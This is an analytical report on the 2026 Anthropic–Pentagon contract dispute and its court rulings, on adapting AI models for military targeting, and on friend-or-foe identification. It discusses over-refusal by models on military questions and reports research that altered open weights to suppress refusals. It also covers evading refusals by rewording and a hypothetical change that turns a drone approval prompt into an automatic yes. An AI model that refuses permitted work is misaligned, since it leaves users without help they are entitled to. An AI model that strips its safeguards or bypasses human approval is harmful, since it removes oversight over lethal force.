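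The dispute began that autumn over GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI models. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March.

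Amodei gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. That is a claim about the product, which tests could confirm or refute. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This is partly a complaint about the law, and it is harder to defend as a supplier's concern.

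Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December explains some of the Pentagon's alarm. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. No commander could sensibly accept having to telephone a supplier during an operation. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, and the company might have meant the offer as flexibility. It was still a bad offer, because an exception that depends on a phone call gives a military less certainty than a flat ban, which at least lets it plan to use something else.

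The dispute worsened again after an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The California record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. But the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the incident weight. Its majority wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the incident left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

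### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Anthropic's head of policy described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would let the department shut it out of contracts, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

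The two threats fit together badly. A product dangerous enough to exclude is an odd thing to requisition, as Lin later observed.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

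Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By September the department was about to move its last classified AI work off Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

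The Pentagon's stated reasons have shifted. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. In November he gave CNBC a simpler reason, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes: "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". His examples were battlefield management and weapons development. That description doesn't match the terms under discussion when the talks failed. RedState reports that Anthropic did permit weapons development, and by the California court's account the company had offered to drop everything except the two prohibitions.

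### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said its contracts set three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and no high-stakes automated decisions.

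The contract language that OpenAI published in February is looser than that summary, which sounds like a list of named prohibitions. It lets the department use the model for all lawful purposes, but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The prohibition is tied to those requirements, and officials may decide that an autonomous weapon already allows the appropriate levels of human judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires. Unpublished parts of the agreement may contain firmer wording.

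OpenAI says that later changes to the law or Pentagon policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. If that is right, OpenAI has the better kind of tied prohibition. But the published text leaves this unclear. It cites the directive by its 2023 date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions department policy without a date. A government lawyer could argue that "policy" there means whatever the policy is now.

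In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety arrangements in the deal "safety theater". He was a rival writing on the day he lost the customer, so his verdict should carry somewhat less weight. OpenAI has said that, besides the clause, it relies on keeping the model in the cloud, running its own safety software and involving security-cleared staff in the work. Those measures could matter more than the contract's wording, although OpenAI's monitoring reportedly could not confirm that a human had reviewed a strike.

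The two agreements differed more in who would interpret them than in their stated aims. Anthropic wanted to forbid a use that the Pentagon might consider lawful. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's own rules as the standard for what was allowed, which probably explains why the Pentagon could sign OpenAI's agreement but not Anthropic's.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two federal statutes, which is why two courts could reach opposite results. One covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use.

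Anthropic challenged the "adversary" designation in California and won a preliminary injunction in March. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, posted on LessWrong, contains the full text. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

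On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had retreated from its main technical argument. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. To change Claude's behaviour the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The remaining issue, Lin wrote, was "trust", and the government distrusted Anthropic largely because the company had criticised it in the press. She found that the designation punished protected speech, denied the company a fair hearing and exceeded what the statute allows.

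She also wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even the ruling most favorable to Anthropic therefore left the Pentagon free to refuse a named prohibition, as long as it did not punish the company for asking for one.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company that trains its model not to do certain things manipulates the model's function, even if it does so openly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they were irrelevant under this statute. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California result, because the law in that case requires an adversary.

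The judges disagreed about free speech. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on military AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the department had still awarded it a contract. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he called the dispute "contractual" because the department acted only after the company rejected the clause. The timing supports him, but Michael's own memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk, and that is hard to treat as a contractual matter.

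The majority also treats two kinds of limit as one. The ban on autonomous weapons was a written promise that Anthropic could not enforce. Refusals are part of the software, because the model declines requests as a result of how the company trained it. The court relied on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, but the example in the California record involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the court also found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. A department might reasonably worry that a supplier will train its written ban into the next version, but it could also test that version, as it already does.

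Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

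Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the statute, as the majority reads it, "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

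The designation under the 2018 act stands, so the government can keep requiring contractors to stop using Claude in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A drone maker that used Claude to write its targeting software would need to replace Claude, regardless of its own view of Anthropic's policy.

### What NSPM-11 orders

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered national security agencies to direct, "to the maximum extent permissible by law, termination for default or for ..." of contracts with certain companies. The order covers companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent with policies" in an earlier section of the memorandum, including when they work as subcontractors.

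The government can terminate a contract for convenience even if the supplier is not at fault, and it normally pays for work already done. If it terminates for default, it treats the supplier as having failed to perform, and the supplier may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement.

The most important policy here requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which troops depend, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Lawyers and reporters have taken this as aimed at suppliers that restrict use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the order as covering companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products", and Breaking Defense interprets it similarly.

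The text is narrower than that. Trump did not order agencies to use an any-lawful-use clause, and a single refusal to sign one is not a repeated pattern. A contractual prohibition also doesn't by itself enable the supplier to prevent the prohibited use. The monitoring tool on Anthropic's government model could not intervene, and the company could not see its scores. A supplier that runs its own safety software in its own cloud, as OpenAI says it does, has more practical power to block a request. Read literally, the control policy is a bigger problem for OpenAI's safeguards than for Anthropic's contract terms, although probably no one in the White House intended that.

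Agencies could still decide that a clause allowing any lawful use is the simplest way to comply, and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy already requires one in the Pentagon's AI contracts. A supplier that seeks to prohibit a specific use now risks losing its existing contracts as well as the next one.

The head of an agency may grant an exception for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. A supplier whose product is hard to replace can therefore keep its limits on use for a while, but a small firm with competitors can't expect the same treatment.

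### Who should decide

The main argument for leaving decisions about military use to the government is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Officials also see secret intelligence that suppliers don't. And if suppliers may restrict military use, so may companies whose politics one dislikes. A supplier allowed to forbid autonomous weapons could also forbid the use of its models to defend a particular ally. If only two or three companies make the best models, each one's policy starts to constrain the government as a law would, without voters having any say in it.

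This is a good argument against letting a supplier interfere with an operation, or change the terms after troops have come to rely on a product, but a much weaker one against letting a supplier decline the sale. Hegseth himself said the department had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. Because the government could buy elsewhere, its right to decide was not in danger. It would be in danger if every capable supplier held out, or if one were far ahead of the rest, and a government could then reasonably ask Congress for the power to compel supply. The government is also less accountable to voters than this argument implies. A department can rewrite its weapons policy without a vote and keep its rules of engagement secret, so voters may not know what policies they are judging.

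A supplier's strongest argument for limiting use is reliability. It knows how its product fails, and engineers in other trades routinely refuse to certify a part for loads it can't bear. At the hearing in May, two judges who doubted Anthropic raised similar concerns about its model. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They gave this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason not to let the model choose whom to kill.

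The Pentagon can reply that it has its own testers and will accept the risk. A supplier could protect itself with a disclaimer, as software companies usually do. That would be enough for a payroll program, but a disclaimer on a weapon doesn't make anyone safer, and most of the risk falls on people near the target, who didn't sign the contract.

A better reply is that a supplier can use reliability as a cover for other objections. Anthropic also told the department that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and no test result could resolve that objection. A supplier whose real concern is reliability should state what result would satisfy it. For the example drone, that might be no more than 2 attacks on 50 protected vehicles, measured by someone other than the supplier. Amodei said in his February statement that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on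 making such systems reliable and that the department had not accepted. The offer counts in the company's favour, but it is vaguer than a threshold at which the ban would lapse.

Many on both sides say that legislatures should set the limits on use, rather than contracts or company policies. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and says the role of companies is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". A contract binds only two parties, who can amend it in private, and it expires. A statute would be public and would bind every supplier, so none would lose business by being careful.

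Congress has bills on these limits before it but has not passed any. Until it does, a supplier that agrees to a clause allowing any lawful use lets the department set the limits, even if the supplier also calls for legislation. Even with a statute, someone would still have to decide whether a given model is good enough for a given weapon.

On balance, the general rule on autonomous weapons belongs in legislation, and a supplier should not supervise operations. A narrow ban on a use that the product demonstrably can't perform is a reasonable stopgap if the buyer knows about it before signing. The supply-chain risk designation is much harder to justify, because ending the contract would have fully addressed the Pentagon's concern about accountability. The designation may also discourage other suppliers from keeping safeguards. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court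 that no company can promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The group includes several senior Democrats. There is still little evidence that suppliers have dropped safeguards for this reason.

### Questions to ask of a clause

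Anyone reviewing a limit on use should ask for the full contract, because a company's summary of it may be stricter than the wording. These questions apply to any of the three kinds of clause:

- Does the clause itself forbid the use, or does it depend on another document? If it depends on Directive 3000.09, does it give a date, and does the date govern the part about human control?
- Who decides whether a use is lawful or falls under the ban? If the buyer's lawyers do, must they tell the supplier what they decided?
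- Which terms prevail if the contract and the supplier's usage policy conflict, and can the supplier change its policy later?
- Does the limit bind every company between the supplier and the unit that fires the weapon?
- How would the supplier find out about a breach? A ban on removing the approval step means little if only the buyer can see the settings.
- What may the supplier do after a breach? Troops need to know that nobody will withdraw the product in the middle of an operation, so a duty to give notice and a period of continued service are better than a right to stop at once.
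- What would end the limit, and who can amend it? A reliability limit should name the test and the tester.
- Which of the weapon's other constraints could the buyer loosen without breaking the clause? For the example drone, a ban on autonomous use leaves the marked area, the list of vehicles and the confidence threshold entirely to the buyer.

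## Adapting the software and the AI model for military use

Even under a contract that bans autonomous use, the buyer is still free to change most of the example drone's limits. Engineers make those changes after the sale, when they fit a general product to one military's targets, networks and procedures. The changes can tighten a limit as easily as loosen it. A unit that will fight beside an ally's tanks can remove that type of tank from the target list in minutes, but the same access lets it add a type. The buyer's level of access depends on the product's design and on who runs it.

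### What adaptation changes

A language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to reply to requests. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and any tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in them. Each request comes with standing instructions, which may say that the users are army medics or that a subject is off limits. Filters are separate programs that check requests and replies and block some of them. Whoever hosts the model, meaning runs it on their own computers, controls who can use it and keeps the logs.

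Most of the example drone's limits are stored settings, which the buyer can change without the supplier's help if the supplier has provided a menu or the source code. Training the recognition model to identify a new type of vehicle requires pictures, computing power and training software, which a military laboratory may have but a frontline unit normally doesn't.

A language model is usually either closed, meaning its supplier keeps the means to alter the weights, or open-weight, meaning anyone can download and change them.

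| Limit | Supplier hosts a closed model | Buyer hosts a closed model | Buyer has open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Supplier retrains the model | Supplier trains a replacement | Buyer or any contractor can retrain it |
| Standing instructions | Buyer adds to the supplier's | Buyer writes most of them | Buyer writes all of them |
| Filters | Supplier runs them | Buyer or its cloud company runs them | Buyer decides whether to have any |
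| Logs of use | Supplier may see them | Buyer keeps them | Buyer keeps them |

The middle column roughly describes the version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon.

A supplier can also give up some of its control by contract. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to an account that SoylentNews reposted. The claim rests on one anonymous source. If it is right, the Pentagon can't change Google's filters by itself, but it has little need to because Google must help change them on request.

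### The case for fewer refusals

Companies train general models for the public, which includes people who should not get help with an air strike. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes. For an officer whose job is to rank those targets, this refusal is a defect. The model may also refuse a medic who asks about nerve-agent casualties or an analyst who asks how a militant group plans its ambushes.

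Refusals are also a crude safety constraint for a weapon. A model can't determine from a typed request alone whether a strike is lawful, so it responds largely to the wording. Soldiers who notice this will reword their requests, and the refusals will then mostly stop people who haven't learned to do the same.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how models refuse military questions. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells military models. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic, common questions that a model was likely to refuse, without help from AI. The team put the questions to 31 public models, searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't", and had another model sort the replies that contained such phrases.

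| Model | Answered | Refused | Evasive or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |

The choice between the two versions of Grok matters to anyone reviewing a system, because the version that reasons before it replies had an answer rate more than 40 percentage points lower. Few people would think of that choice as a safety setting. Claude's blank replies probably came from filters outside the model, which FitzGerald and colleagues consider much easier to remove than behaviour learned in training.

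The figures don't show how often an officer would encounter refusals in a normal day, because the veterans chose questions likely to trigger them. The companies have also since replaced most of these models. But even a tenth of GPT 5.2's refusal rate would mean about one refusal in every ten questions, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a radio.

A bigger weakness is that the test contains no requests a model should refuse, so a model that complied with every request would get full marks. It would get full marks even if its answers were wrong, because the test counts any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer.

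### What else changes when the refusals go

EdgeRunner had earlier trained gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI publishes, further on military material. The military version answered 3.0 per cent of the veterans' questions, the same as the original, so the extra training had not changed how often the model refused. FitzGerald and colleagues then altered the military version's weights to suppress refusals to varying degrees and repeated the tests. The last three columns give the change in scores relative to the unaltered military model.

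| Version | Questions answered | Military tests | General tests | Test of common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.0% | – | – | – |
| Moderately altered | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| Strongly altered | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |

The moderate version's average scores barely fell, but it became noticeably worse at rejecting popular falsehoods about health, law and politics, an ability nobody had set out to change. The strong version's score on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft also fell by 24 per cent. When the team read wrong answers from heavily altered versions, they found that the reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often, with no clear pattern, so a user could not tell from the style of a reply that it was wrong.

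It is harder to tell whether narrow changes like these weaken other safe behaviour, and the study offers only partial evidence. Rejecting a falsehood requires accuracy more than restraint, and FitzGerald and colleagues did not test whether the altered model would still refuse to help with a war crime or still protect personal data. They also used only one technique, and a model trained for military work from the start might lose less.

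Their recommendations are hard to reconcile. They want closed military models to reach "zero refusals", but they also want developers to remove only the behaviour that blocks a mission. A model with zero refusals would also comply with requests it should refuse, such as one for a plan to kill prisoners.

A buyer could avoid the conflict by setting two targets. Military lawyers would write 100 lawful requests and 100 unlawful ones, and the model would have to answer at least 98 of the lawful requests and decline at least 98 of the unlawful ones. Officers may object that commanders and courts martial, not software, should stop unlawful orders. They are right about who bears responsibility, but if a model meets the target for lawful requests, requiring it to decline unlawful ones as well would hinder lawful users very little.

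### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

The Pentagon proposed contract wording that set only the first kind of target, without a number. The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on them in September 2026. An amendment to OpenAI's 2025 agreement, labelled P00003, listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. The drafters defined these as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 in a separate document, dated 6 February 2026 and signed by both sides.

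OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson told The Intercept that the document seemed to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's lawyer gave a less consistent account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said P00003 was not the final version and promised the "correct document" without giving a date. A Pentagon official who had offered to explain the mix-up stopped replying.

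On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that refuses as little as possible, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the wording. There is no proof that OpenAI accepted it. The February signature would prove this only if OpenAI signed the same text that was released, which is disputed. A later amendment, dated 27 February, has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

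Both denials concern a particular phrase, and a contract can require the same thing in other words. OpenAI's later statements don't clear this up. In late November, Broadband Breakfast listed the same company limits as before, on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. These limits restrict how the model is used and don't cover how often it refuses.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but a model that rarely refuses requests could still run behind strict filters. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, though the lawsuit hardly affects documents that came from the government.

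### Shared data and engineers

The same release ran to more than 400 pages and covered all four companies that won Pentagon agreements in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports an "information sharing" provision in each agreement. It commits the company and the department to exchange data and staff knowledge while they build the prototypes. This is sensible engineering, because the supplier needs to see how analysts phrase their requests to find out which refusals hinder their work, and officers need to talk to the supplier to learn where the model is unreliable.

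OpenAI's February amendment goes further and places company engineers inside the military to help staff install and use the system. They can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. OpenAI describes its staff as a safeguard, and an engineer on site may notice misuse that no filter would catch. But the amendment gives the engineers the job of making the system useful, and commanders in the middle of a campaign will judge them by that. An engineer who can quickly change an instruction or a filter will be given many reasons to do so. A supplier that wants its engineers to act as a check should have them report to someone other than the manager responsible for customer satisfaction.

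The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government withheld in full. Biddle found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI. That may mean little, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

### Cloud hosting and autonomous weapons

OpenAI relies heavily on running its models in the cloud to keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it says it will not supply "guardrails off" models or install its models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as the one inside a drone. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so the agreement can't lead to them.

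Horowitz concedes that the argument holds for a drone that must attack without a data link. Companies building such drones use compact onboard software instead. Biddle cites a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones whose software runs on Nvidia chips.

It doesn't work for autonomous weapons in general, because the US definition depends on who selects the target, not on where the software runs. A gun that defends an airbase can be connected to a data centre by cable, and a drone can receive its target before launch and need no link afterwards.

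Suppose a remote model analyzes a morning's surveillance images and picks out 40 vehicles, and the headquarters software sends the coordinates to 40 drones. If an officer examines and approves each vehicle, the drones are semi-autonomous, though the officer sees only the vehicles the model picked. If the coordinates go straight to the drones, the system as a whole selects and attacks targets without an operator. The model runs in the cloud in both cases, and the drones could be identical. The approval step in the headquarters software prevents the second arrangement, so a reviewer should examine that step.

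Militaries already use language models at this earlier stage. US Central Command used Anthropic's model for work that included "target identification" in the bombing of Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Biddle cites. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. No public evidence connects the model to that strike, but his answer shows that a supplier may know little about how its product is used.

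In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI writes that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", though it promises to scrutinize them more closely. It also writes that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". The principles instead require people to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area and the duration.

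Those conditions closely match the example drone with its approval step removed, a version the US scheme counts as autonomous. The February statement rules out using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, while the July principles rule out only those without "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". OpenAI says the principles apply to its existing Pentagon work and presents the earlier restrictions as consistent with them. A reviewer should ask which text the company would apply to a headquarters system that feeds information to drones.

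Cloud hosting does let the supplier correct a fault for every user at once, and a log on the supplier's servers is harder for a unit to lose or edit. But the supplier may not be able to see much on a classified network, and OpenAI accepts in its principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in sensitive settings.

### Models with open weights

The promise about hosting covers only the models in OpenAI's agreement. The company has already published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, and EdgeRunner turned that model into a military product and removed most of its refusals. OpenAI can't switch off or update downloaded copies. The model handles only text, so it can't recognise a tank from a drone's camera, but it could help write a target list on an offline laptop.

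Refusals in a published model are a default setting that a competent contractor can change, and the supplier has no practical way to enforce a usage policy on whoever downloads the model. Any lasting limit therefore has to come from the buyer's own software, orders and records, or from the law.

Open weights also have advantages for safety. The buyer can keep one tested version for years, and no company can alter or withdraw it during a war. An auditor can test the exact model that a unit used without the supplier's permission. Open weights also resolve the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier might hold a veto over operations. But the buyer loses the one outside party with a reason to object, so it has to find someone else to fill that role.

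### The records a reviewer needs

Public records show little about such changes. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists two changes to OpenAI's agreement since the award. The end date was extended by a year to June 2027, and the potential value rose by one dollar. Neither change suggests a dispute over refusals. In 2025, the Pentagon's AI office did not fully answer when DefenseScoop asked whether it had vetted the four companies' models before signing.

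In October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance that lets its contracting staff request information on a model's training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance is meant to keep political bias out of language models, but the same information would help someone reviewing a targeting system.

The White House memorandum behind the guidance also covers companies that resell another developer's model. They may have to disclose any filters, standing instructions or retraining they have added, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). National security systems are exempt, although the White House encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. Weapons buyers should require these disclosures in the contract instead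 of relying on the guidance.

A useful record lists the old and new values, the reason for the change, and who made and approved it. Part of the record for the example drone might look like this:

| Change | Made by | Reason given | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition model 4 replaced by model 5 | Supplier | Finds vehicles under netting | Did anyone repeat the wrong-attack test on model 5? |
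| Confidence threshold cut from 0.90 to 0.85 | Army software team | Trials showed many missed tanks | Which officer accepted the added risk? |
| "Engineering vehicle" added to the target list | The unit | Enemy is using armoured bulldozers | Will the model also accept a farmer's digger? |
| Approval prompt now counts as a yes after 10 seconds | Supplier's engineer at the unit | Operators are overloaded | Who approved the drone as an autonomous weapon? |

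The last entry is the most serious, although it looks like a small convenience. If the operator doesn't respond, the drone now proceeds as if the attack were approved, which makes it operator-supervised rather than semi-autonomous. The supplier could still truthfully tell a visitor that the operator sees a prompt before every attack.

For a language model, the record should also include the standing instructions, the filter settings and whether the model reasons before it replies, since that choice alone made a large difference to Grok's behavior. The record should include each version's results on lawful and unlawful requests. If the system proposes targets, the log should show what the model proposed, what the officer approved and how long the officer took.

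Someone with no stake in the delivery date should hold the master copy of the log, and the people who change the settings should not be able to edit it. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It shows whether the model in a drone is the one in the log. The reviewer can pick a few drones at random from a unit's store and compare their fingerprints and settings with the log.

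## Telling friendly forces from unknown ones

A weapon with the right settings, and a log showing that nobody has altered them, can still attack its own side if it can't identify friendly forces. Radar can detect an approaching object without showing whose it is, so militaries use identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal and checks for a valid reply from friendly equipment. IFF works as a safety constraint when a weapon or its crew must hold fire on anything that replies correctly. Most experience with it comes from aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles.

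### How IFF works

When an aircraft appears on radar, a linked radio called an interrogator sends it a coded signal. The aircraft's transponder, another radio, checks that the signal is genuine, works out the reply from a secret key and transmits it. The interrogator checks the reply and compares its direction and distance with those of the radar contact. If everything matches, the crew sees the contact marked as a friend.

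The interrogator also checks when the reply arrives. Radio waves take about two-thirds of a millisecond to travel 100 km and back, and the transponder adds a predictable delay. A reply outside the expected window may come from a different aircraft, or from an enemy playing back a recording of a real reply. Keys also expire, typically after a day, so a unit that misses a delivery of new ones can no longer use the system.

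According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), all coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted exchange called Mode 4. US and NATO forces have since moved to Mode 5, which has stronger encryption and ties each exchange to the time of day, so a recorded reply becomes invalid almost immediately. Mode 5 also spreads the signal over a wider band, which makes it harder to jam. The transponder can send the aircraft's own number and, at a second level, its position from satellite navigation. Just before firing, a shooter can send a final query that a transponder answers even if the pilot has left it on standby.

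A new standard takes years to spread, because both the aircraft and everyone who might shoot at them need it. In September 2016 the US Army began operational tests of new software for the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. The software was meant partly to improve the Patriot's Mode 5 interrogator, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

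A valid reply is good evidence of a friend, since an enemy would need a current key to fake it. A contact that doesn't reply remains unknown, because it could be an enemy, a civilian without a military transponder, or a friend whose equipment isn't working.

### Why a friend may not reply

A broken or switched-off transponder can be enough to cause a friendly-fire incident, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* pointed out. Identification can also fail because the crew loaded yesterday's key, the aircraft's clock is wrong, or an ally uses an older mode or hasn't received that day's keys. An enemy can also transmit noise on the IFF frequencies, which may block identification of every friendly aircraft in the area at once.

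The fault can also lie with the side requesting identification. A ship's interrogator may fail, or it may receive a valid reply and attach it to the wrong contact on the screen. The aircraft's crew can't detect either error because their own equipment is working properly.

Militaries therefore want a second source, usually a network on which friendly forces share their positions. Aircraft can report their positions over Link 16, the radio network that connects US ships and aircraft. If a silent contact appears where a friendly aircraft has just reported itself, it is probably that aircraft. After the 2003 war in Iraq, the US Army was speeding up a similar system called Blue Force Tracking, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). But a network can show only the forces connected to it, and an enemy can corrupt the positions they report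 by jamming satellite navigation.

### Counting the silent aircraft

Suppose 200 friendly and 5 enemy aircraft are flying in an area. The base rate, which is the share of objects in an area that actually are targets, is 5 in 205, or 2.4 per cent. If 2 per cent of the friendly aircraft have failed identification equipment, 4 of them are silent. The 5 enemy aircraft are silent too, so 4 of the 9 silent aircraft are friendly.

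Although IFF works on 98 per cent of friendly aircraft, a crew that fires at every aircraft that doesn't reply will shoot at almost as many friends as enemies. The ratio of friends to enemies depends heavily on the circumstances.

| Situation | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Friends among the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 5 | 44% |
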